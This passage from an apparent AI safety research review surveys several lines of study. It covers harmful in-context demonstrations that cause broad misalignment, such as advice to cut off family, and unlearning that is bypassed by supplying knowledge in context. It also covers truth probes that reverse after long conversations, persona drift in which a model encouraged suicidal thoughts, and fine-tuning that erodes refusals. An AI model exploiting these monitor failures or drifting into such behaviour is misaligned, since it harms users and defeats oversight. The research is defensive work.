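| Finance | 30.6% misaligned | 0.6% misaligned |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% misaligned | 0.8% misaligned |

The difference was 30 percentage points for finance and about 32 for sports. It was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, health, physical risk or crime. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after seeing the demonstrations, but recommended learning some of the language and meeting people after seeing the documents. Human raters who did not know which version had produced each answer found nearly the same gap,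 so an error by the judging model is unlikely to explain it.

Further tests with the financial advice show what made the difference:

| How the same eight harmful answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations of how the assistant responds | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, with a label calling them bad examples | 0% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
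| Documents | 0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format did little by itself, and even a record of the assistant's own bad answers had only a small effect. It mattered more whether the prompt presented the answers as behavior to continue. The content also mattered, since an instruction to continue in the manner of safe documents produced no misaligned answers.

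This narrows the earlier claim considerably. Harmful examples in a prompt can still cause broad misalignment, but in these experiments the model also needed a reason to treat them as a pattern for its own behavior. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following could explain much of the result, because a model told to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice if it follows the instruction. The plain demonstrations are better evidence of a broader effect, because they contained no such instruction and still changed the model's answers about loneliness and philosophy.

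### More examples, and other models

The number of examples did not have the effect that the Bayesian account would suggest. Liu and colleagues varied it from 2 to 64 and counted misaligned answers among the coherent ones:

| Number of demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
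| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

With financial advice, the effect was largest with two examples. As more were added, the model refused more often and the rate fell. Perhaps the model detects harm more easily in a long series of reckless answers. But the test used only one series of examples for each topic, so the particular examples added or the length of the prompt could also explain the fall. A tester who tried only long prompts would have underestimated the problem, whereas in the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, a tester who tried too few examples could miss the change.

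The effect also depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, about 11 points for finance, and Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect for false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a small screening test. The test had only 32 answers per condition, so the true rate for any of these three models could still be as high as about 9%. Gemini's rate in the same test was about 41%, which is good evidence that the three are much less susceptible to this kind of prompt.

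A model that resists one kind of prompt may not resist another. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short scenarios in which an agent had already taken three harmful steps and had to choose the next one. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose a safe step. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included an instruction to stay consistent with the history, they usually chose a harmful one. The same instruction had little effect after a harmless history, which fits the finding that harmful content has more effect when combined with a reason to continue it. But the models were continuing the scenario's course of action, so the test does not show that their answers to unrelated questions would have changed.

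### Marking context as evidence

If presentation matters this much, developers may be able to reduce the risk by labeling what goes into the context. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini by prompting it to imitate the harmful answers. Between 40% and 56% of responses were misaligned without a system message, but none of the 105 responses in each test were misaligned when a system message labeled the material as untrusted evidence. The model could still find and use facts in that material. However, the researchers used fixed prompts and did not try to rewrite them to get around the label.

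Labels may also need to identify where text came from. Grok followed a harmful pattern in 35% of its answers when the financial advice appeared in the assistant's own history, but in 1% when the same advice appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's rate differed little between the two. A developer who merged messages, search results and past actions into one block of text would remove a cue that protects some models.

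This approach works for only some of what the office agent reads. The developer can label an email that describes an unapproved purchase as evidence. But the agent is supposed to imitate other texts, including templates, worked examples and its own notes on how to do a job. If one of these contains a bad practice, labeling it as evidence would also stop the agent from learning the good practices around it, so someone would have to check the content.

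Nobody yet knows how this distinction works inside a model. Liu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of a smaller open model that tracked the combination of harmful content and an instruction to continue it. Steering along that direction did not reliably change how often the model gave misaligned answers, so the direction may correlate with the behavior without causing it.

### Filtered knowledge under later training

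Data filtering and unlearning should work until the system acquires the missing knowledge elsewhere, whether through new training or through its context. These two routes are very different.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed topics, without any clear loss of other abilities.

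The researchers then fine-tuned these models on the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining, usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. An agent whose weights change through everyday work would get much more harmless training than dangerous training, so filtering looks like the safer choice for such a system.

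Newer work has found similar results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained a model against medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects. The result concerns fine-tuning, so it does not show what the model could do with a medical textbook in its context.

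### Filtered knowledge supplied in context

Filtering gave little protection against knowledge supplied in the context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with using the abstract as well as with recall. A model with both protections was therefore safer than a model with only one. But no combination withstood fine-tuning on dangerous text followed by questions with the abstracts supplied. Both conditions could arise in a system that updates its weights and also looks things up.

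The researchers designed these questions to be trivial for someone without training in biology who had the abstract. The test therefore shows that filtered models can find and use a supplied fact, but not that they could plan a difficult project from a stack of papers. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can usually search for the same material directly, which limits how much the model adds. This is a fair point about isolated facts, but it is less reassuring about a capable model that can explain the material, connect it with other sources and correct the user's mistakes.

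Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that the problem extends beyond looking up missing facts. In their hypothetical example, a model must not reason about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer completely removes the concept of a tiger, the model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so a user can describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

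In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material. For a suitable prompt,

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

A better unlearning method would not help, because unlearning can at best produce a model like one that never trained on the forbidden material, and the argument applies to that model too.

The argument probably weakens as the amount of information the user must supply grows. A user can describe a tiger in one sentence, but a dangerous laboratory procedure might take hundreds of pages, along with practical knowledge that nobody has written down, and a user who could supply all of that would hardly need the model. Filtering could therefore remain useful for complex subjects even though it fails for simple concepts. Shumailov and colleagues offer an argument and an example, but they do not measure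 how complex a subject must be for filtering to remain useful.

### Filtering the context as well

Developers can also filter the context, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning needs continual checks on what enters and leaves the model. They expect these checks to be imperfect, since whether a question is dangerous can depend on its context. For example, a question about big striped animals is harmless until an earlier message has defined the forbidden animal. They also consider training the model to treat some subjects as off limits, but this requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user could learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

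O'Brien and colleagues think the same weakness could be useful when a model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that only trusted users can reach. A vaccine researcher could then get help from the model that an untrusted user could not. This would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because their users decide what goes into the context.

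Unlearning could instead block the use of supplied facts, as circuit breaking does, but this can lead to wrong or meaningless answers. In one example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), a model that had unlearned facts about an author from Karachi placed her childhood in Tokyo, and another produced gibberish. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes a form of unlearning that lets the model use such facts again when a user supplies them. That would suit a firm that has removed a customer's records and later receives them again with permission. For dangerous knowledge, it would restore the access that Shumailov and colleagues warn about, so a developer would have to decide for each subject whether the model may use supplied facts.

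Stored memory would make the filtering harder, since pieces that look harmless on their own can arrive months apart. A filter would have to check each item when it arrives and also check the items the agent retrieves together.

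## Measurements of probes and steering as context grows

In the prompting experiments, researchers judged models by their answers. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations and check whether a probe that works at the start of a conversation still works later, with the weights unchanged.

To fit a linear probe, a developer records the model's activations at one layer, often at the last token of each labeled statement. Logistic regression then finds the direction $w$ and offset $b$ that best separate true statements from false ones. A new statement with activations $h$ gets the score $\varphi = w \cdot h + b$, and a positive score counts as "true". Activations also depend on everything earlier in the context, so the direction may not still represent truth when the context changes, whether it is used for probing or steering.

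### Factuality probes over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested probes mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions, balanced so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). They gave the model each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations as it processed the answer. They fitted the probe on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest to check it.

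They summarized the results in a margin score. For a set of questions $Q$, let $a_i^+$ be the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other answer. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\varphi(q_i, a_i^+) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means that the probe generally scores factual answers higher. Here is an example with two questions and invented scores:

| Question | Factual answer | Scores before (factual, other) | Difference | Scores after (factual, other) | Difference |
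|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an X-ray show a chakra? | No | 2.5, −1.5 | 4.0 | −1.0, 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Are chakras a spiritual idea? | Yes | 2.0, −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Margin | | | 7.0 | | −2.0 |

The margin turns negative even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. If every score falls by the same amount, the margin stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would give different results. In one of the real conversations, all the answers shifted somewhat toward "not factual".

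In the first test, a short prompt has a user announce that it is opposite day and ask for the opposite of each real answer. Two examples follow, including the statement that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of the prompt, the probe scored false answers above true ones. The scores from a probe for ethical answers also reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first probe had found something closer to "the answer the model should give", which normally matches the truth. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and refitted the probe, to find a direction that tracked factuality whether or not the prompt asked for false answers.

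They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The refitted probe held up on generic questions but reversed on questions about the topic:

| Conversation | Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | Correct answers afterward | Margin afterward |
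|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Consciousness | The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The probe failed on the same topics as the model, which is the worst pattern for a monitor. A developer who occasionally tested the probe on generic facts would not detect the failure, because the probe would pass.

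The margin reversed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's messages from the consciousness conversation. The earlier replayed conversation might have been a poor substitute for a real one, since models sometimes notice text they did not write. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking.

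Fiction had a much weaker effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. The readings barely changed after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun at a user's request. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma, but still much less than after the conversations. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in behavior, where harmful answers had far more effect when presented as examples of the assistant's conduct than when presented as documents.

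Reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smaller model may have been worse at using the context, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer in this respect.

The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a direction to activations just before the answer, so that adding it made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made "yes" less likely, though after the consciousness conversation it still worked roughly as intended. So a developer who had checked steering in one long conversation could not rely on it in another.

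The study used only a few conversations, and most of them were dramatic, with topics such as chakras that an office agent would rarely discuss. Nobody has shown that a month of routine purchasing would reverse a probe's reading of "this order needs approval", but the experiments are a good reason to test for it.

### When length itself is the problem

A simpler reason some probes fail in long contexts is that they average their scores over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of a few lines has almost no effect when the rest is a large amount of harmless code. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, which could run to about a million tokens. Another probe, trained on short prompts, missed 10%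 of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones.

Training on long prompts reduced the first probe's miss rate to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. Another probe, which took fewer resources to train, averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest result. Although trained only on shorter prompts, it missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless ones. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

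A probe fitted on short prompts still worked after hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, which is some of the best evidence that probes can transfer. It also suggests that length alone does not change what a direction represents. However, unlike the conversations about consciousness and chakras, the code did not give the model a new role.

The evidence on steering is also mixed. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B toward chosen concepts over 20 turns. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 36% to 10% with one common method, partly because the model got stuck repeating itself, but only from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method. *DIAL* (2026) also found that steering weakened over a conversation, and that including earlier turns in the training data reduced this weakening. *VERS* (2026), however, found no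 fading when it steered a model at about 36 paragraph breaks within one long answer.

### Sparse autoencoders and time

A probe tests for one concept that the developer has chosen. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature means, which could help them find a dangerous concept that nobody thought to probe for.

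Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this method neglects how activations change over a text. In simplified form, a sparse autoencoder minimizes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\lVert x_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $D$ is the dictionary, $z_t$ gives the strength of each feature, and $R$ is a penalty for using many features. The penalty has a separate term for each token. In Bayesian terms, adding separate penalties amounts to multiplying separate probabilities:

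$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

The method thus assumes that each token's features are independent of those at every other token, and that the typical number of active features is constant throughout the text.

Neither assumption fits real activations. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text, and that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that earlier features help reconstruct later activations.

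Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues' alternative, splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the context and a part that is new. It reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between its predictable part and the slow-changing component of the activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the ordinary autoencoders. In dialogues, only the predictable part clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's.

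A monitor built on ordinary features might therefore respond mainly to the latest words and miss a role that the model has taken on gradually. The researchers did not test this on a safety task. Their method also uses one dictionary for the whole text, so it would not necessarily help if a direction's meaning reversed. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another design that assumes high-level information stays constant within a sequence. That assumption seems reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but less so for a conversation in which the model changes sides.

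### Persona drift and activation limits

If a change of role causes some of these failures, it would help to measure the role directly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average activations. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal assistant behavior minus the average for the roles it fully adopted.

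Other models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal position on the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in a model's position, which suggests that ordinary requests can bring a model back. Models far from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, though drift did not always lead to harm.

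To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, each activation $h$ becomes

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ on the axis. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. An activation at position 12 stays as it is, while one at position 4 moves up by 6. Unlike ordinary steering, capping leaves the model alone while it behaves normally.

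When prompts assigned a harmful persona, capping with the best settings for Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. The same settings did not lower overall scores on four ability tests. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested contact with other people.

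The finding about coding is reassuring for an office agent, which mostly does similar bounded tasks, but it covers only 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied much longer coding sessions across 23 models and found substantial drift in some of them, starting almost immediately in some cases and after tens of steps in others. Compressing the earlier context did not reliably undo the drift, but a single corrective prompt largely restored the assistant's manner.

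### Changed beliefs or a changed role

Gemma may have come to believe what it said about chakras, or it may have been playing a part. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as a change in a model's stated answers or actions, and by that definition Gemma's beliefs changed. In Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian model, such shifts are also changes in belief, but the beliefs are about which hidden concept fits the context. A monitor's designer needs to know whether the model still represents the truth internally while it says something else.

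Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-playing explanation, which accounts well for the swings during the argument, the weak effect of stories, and why another model's script worked about as well as a live conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides further support. Prompts and examples that had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures barely changed what truth probes measured. Fine-tuning on a character also had little effect, and the resulting models defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged. Models with emergent misalignment defended their false claims 56% of the time, and their truth-probe readings moved much further. Some kinds of training may therefore change more than the role a model plays.

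These results are hard to reconcile fully with the reversals in Gemma. The models, probes and prompts all differed, and a long conversation may affect a model more than a description of a character does.

A reversed probe does not show that the truth has disappeared from the activations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model plays a game in which it tells a secret to an ally and lies about it to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 with rivals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. With allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so the first probe could not separate them. But the prompt stated the secret, so the second probe may only have detected a copy of it.

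von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried a similar remedy on models playing characters such as flat-earthers. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Their own probe, which had also trained on questions where the model was told to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 on the same scale for Llama 3.3 70B. But they tested only single-turn conversations, and the similar opposite-day training in Lampinen and colleagues' study did not prevent reversals in longer ones.

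If the model is playing a role, probes remain promising. A developer could train them on many roles and long conversations, and use the Assistant Axis to detect when the model has left the role in which the probe works. Capping activations along this axis might also keep the model in that role, though nobody has tested whether this prevents a factuality probe from reversing.

If the model's beliefs have changed, a better probe will not solve the problem. An office agent that now represents "approval is optional" as true would not be lying when it said so, and an accurate lie detector would not flag the statement. The developer would have to compare the agent's claim with the firm's written policy. That check is useful under either explanation, because a reversed probe gives the same reading in both cases.

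## Experiments with weights that change in use

Lampinen and colleagues found that probes could reverse in a model whose weights never changed. When a system also updates its weights in use, the effects of its safety training may change too, because refusals and other safe behavior depend on the same weights as the rest of what the model does. The effect depends largely on whether the system discards each update after one answer or keeps it.

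### How test-time training works

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, worked with specialized models, image classifiers that had to name objects in blurred or noisy pictures. A new picture comes without a label, so the system can't train on naming the object in it. Instead, it trains on a substitute task that supplies its own answers, which is to rotate the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predict the angle. The network's early layers serve both tasks, and separate branches then name the object and predict the angle. For each picture, the system does the following:

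1. It makes a batch of copies, cropped and flipped at random.
2. It takes ten gradient steps on the shared layers to reduce the error in predicting angles.
3. It names the object, using the updated shared layers.
4. It discards the update and returns to its original weights.

This helps only if the two tasks are related. On video frames, it raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but made no difference for airplanes, where the angle is less informative.

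Sun and colleagues also tested an online version, which takes one training step per picture and keeps the change. On pictures with many kinds of severe damage, its accuracy was more than triple the ordinary classifier's and was still rising near the end of 50,000 pictures. On undamaged pictures, accuracy showed no clear trend over the same number of updates, an encouraging sign that small updates don't have to ruin a model eventually. They suggest that the online version did well partly because it was free to forget the original kind of picture, and that forgetting was harmless in their setting. Forgetting is not harmless for safety, because an office agent may go for months without a dangerous request and still has to refuse the next one.

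Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the idea to language models. Their main test was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to another grid. The system turns the examples into training data by hiding the answer to one, predicting it from the others, and repeating this for each example. It also rotates the grids and swaps their colors to create more training items, up to 250 per puzzle. It trains briefly on these items and then answers the real question.

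Updating the weights during use raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on 80 puzzles from 5% to 29%. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the full public validation set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. Both gains were measured against models that already had the examples in their prompts, so the weight updates improved accuracy beyond what in-context learning had achieved.

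### The size of a low-rank update

Akyürek and colleagues did not retrain the whole model for each puzzle. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so the system trains only

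$$16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 131{,}072$$

numbers, less than 1% of the original. The pair of thin matrices is called an adapter. It is small enough for a developer to store one for each task or customer, and removing it restores the tested model exactly.

A small adapter can still have a large effect, since $BA$ can change every entry of $W$. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but not how large it can be in each. The update is therefore bounded only if the developer also limits its magnitude.

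Separate adapters did better than a shared one on ARC, but the shared adapter did better on BIG-Bench Hard. So developers may have a reason to pool what a system learns from related tasks, despite the risk that a bad lesson from one task will affect the others.

### Which updates developers are likely to keep

Test-time training with a reset would not help an office agent remember its first week. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways to update the same small language model (Qwen3-8B) and gives some idea of what developers might use instead. The comparison covers monthly changes to facts in Wikipedia, six years of company filings, chains of tasks in an email program, and three unrelated subjects in sequence. The table leaves out a few methods with similar or weaker results.

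| How the system learns | What it keeps | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting its own instructions or a playbook of advice | Text | Learned quickly; a playbook helped with email tasks | Often lost its gains when the subject changed |
| Self-distillation, in which its previous version acts as teacher | All weights | Built up knowledge across subjects and years | Handled changed facts badly |
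| Reinforcement learning from scored answers | All weights | Learned changed facts with little harm to others | Got worse when the scores were noisy |
| Test-time training with a reset | Nothing | Little forgetting | Little lasting improvement |

No method was best in every setting. The playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step email chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, so a developer could improve an office agent considerably through text that people can read. But according to the comparison, methods based on prompts alone are insufficient in most of its settings. A developer who wants an agent to improve steadily over months therefore has a reason to change its weights and keep the changes. The successful weight-changing methods changed all the weights instead of adding a small adapter.

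The comparison measured ability, not safety, and the methods might rank differently on a larger model. In its Wikipedia test, the researchers also checked each model on facts that had not changed and did not appear in the updates. With self-distillation, the score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the method is meant to keep a model close to its previous version. This drop is a useful warning for safety because refusals are in much the same position as those facts. An update about invoices contains nothing that would reinforce refusing a request for a weapon.

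### Harmless training and refusals

Researchers knew about this risk before agents began to learn during use. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that customers could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data, though less than by using harmful data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that safety training and abilities are not stored in separate weights, so learning in either area can overwrite the other.

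The damage varies widely. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 9,000 examples of simple language tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B learned to classify the sentiment of short texts, its average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests rose from 32% to 49%. The average increase over all models and tasks was 7.7 percentage points. The rate fell in a few cases, such as when GLM-4-9B learned to sort news stories by topic (23% to 20%). Even so, a developer can't assume that training on a particular harmless task will preserve safety.

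*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a larger effect. Its models complied with about 2% of harmful requests before training on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text, and with 20% to 60% afterward. Some of these models had learned good values from documents included from the start of pretraining. They still did better than the others on tests of values, but were not clearly better at keeping their refusals. This agrees with the mixed evidence on values taught before the task, and suggests that an agent's values and its refusals can change separately.

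Even a temporary update can make a model less safe. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that adapting models to the user's own plain prompt increased the share of harmful requests that produced at least one unsafe answer in ten tries. The average rose from 4% to 17%, though the effect on larger models was small. Resetting the model stops damage from building up, but only after it has answered.

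A little calculus shows why learning one task can affect safety at all. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of a loss that measures unsafe behavior. A small learning step of size $\eta$ changes the safety loss to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, \langle g_{\text{safe}},\, g \rangle.$$

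Learning the task also makes the model safer if the two gradients point in similar directions, so that their inner product is positive, and less safe if they point in opposing directions. Sun and colleagues gave the same kind of condition for when practice at predicting angles helps a classifier name objects. Nothing in ordinary training on invoices or chemistry makes the inner product positive, so the side effect on safety could be good or bad.

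### Repeating safety examples

The simplest repair is to mix some of the original safety training data into each update. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* added 3,000 safety samples to the 60,000 chemistry samples, and compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 2% for every model. That is a large benefit from less than 5% of the data, which makes this method the baseline for judging other repairs. It requires the developer to keep the safety data and control each update.

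Training on safety samples also restores only the behavior those samples cover. An office agent that had learned to skip approvals would not necessarily unlearn this from examples about weapons and fraud. Dubiński and colleagues found that later training on harmless examples still left misaligned answers to two of eight questions when the prompt contained a cue from the insecure code. They got consistent results with a different set of harmless examples, so the choice of examples probably does not explain the remaining misalignment.

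### Limiting what an update can change

A developer can also restrict the update itself, for example by penalizing the model when its answers move away from those of a reference version, as in preference training. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several training objectives on harmless tasks and found almost no drift in the model's persona with such a penalty, regardless of the amount of training. ORPO, an objective that combines imitating good answers with contrasting good and bad ones, did equally well. Other objectives produced more drift at the largest training budgets.

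The choice of reference matters more when updates repeat. If each update may move the model at most $\delta$ from its previous version, then after $n$ updates it could be up to $n\delta$ from the version testers examined. If the reference is always the tested version, the limit stays at $\delta$, but the model may eventually reach that limit and be unable to learn more. In the comparison of continual learning methods, self-distillation used the previous version as its teacher, so it had no fixed reference.

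Another option is to select which examples the model trains on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats safety as a condition that must hold throughout a sequence of tasks, not just at the end. Measuring safety after every step would take a lot of computation, because it requires altering the weights in many directions and testing whether the model remains safe. The method instead leaves out examples with unusually large gradients, which would change the weights most. In tests on four tasks in sequence, training on examples with moderate gradients preserved a region of safe weights about as wide as the original model's. An office agent trained this way might learn less from surprising cases, including some that its employer most wants it to learn from.

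Gradient projection works directly on the inner product in the earlier formula. Suppose that $U$ contains perpendicular directions, each of length one, that the developer wants to protect. Projection removes the part of the update that lies along them:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U(U^{\top} g).$$

For example, a model with two weights might have a learning gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a safety gradient of $(-1, 0)$. Their inner product is $-3$, so an ordinary step would make the model less safe. Projection changes the learning gradient to $(0, 4)$, which leaves safety unchanged to a first approximation but reduces learning somewhat.

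Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, used projection the other way round, to protect general ability from safety training. They estimated which directions support abilities such as reasoning and coding, then removed those directions from each safety update. In a test with two stages of safety training, their method raised the average gain across measures of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness from 34% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 20% to 33% in Llama 3.1 8B. Safety training with fewer side effects would make frequent repairs easier to accept, but the experiment does not show whether the safety survives later learning.

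An existing method, Safe LoRA, does project the task update to protect safety. Wang, Kou and colleagues object that this can remove useful learning when the safety and task directions overlap, as they do in the two-weight example. Projection is also accurate only for small steps around the current weights, so the protected directions go out of date as the model learns. Sun, Zhang and colleagues therefore recalculate theirs at regular intervals.

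### A reusable safety adapter

SafeGene adds a safety adapter to the task update without changing the update itself. Wang, Kou and colleagues start with a safe model and a copy whose safety they have slightly weakened. They train a low-rank adapter that makes the weakened copy respond to harmful requests as the safe model does, and they add a loss term that preserves its answers to harmless ones. They then keep the adapter only in the layers that react more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones.

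To repair a newly fine-tuned model, they attach the same adapter and adjust one number, $\alpha_\ell$, for each chosen layer $\ell$:

$$W_\ell' = W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\, \Delta W_{\text{safe}, \ell}.$$

Each $\alpha_\ell$ starts at 1, and a handful of safety examples from the new domain are enough to tune it. The repair trains one number per layer, while a new rank-16 adapter would train 131,072 numbers for a single matrix of the size described earlier.

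Across five models and four tasks, Wang and colleagues found that SafeGene lowered the average rate of harmful answers by 11.5 percentage points compared with the fine-tuned models, with little change in task accuracy. On Qwen2.5-7B, it balanced safety and accuracy better than Safe LoRA and two other methods. The reduction in harmful answers was much smaller for Llama 3 8B, at about 3 to 8 points. The repaired models were still far from safe. After SafeGene, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the sentiment task gave harmful answers 35% of the time, slightly more than before fine-tuning.

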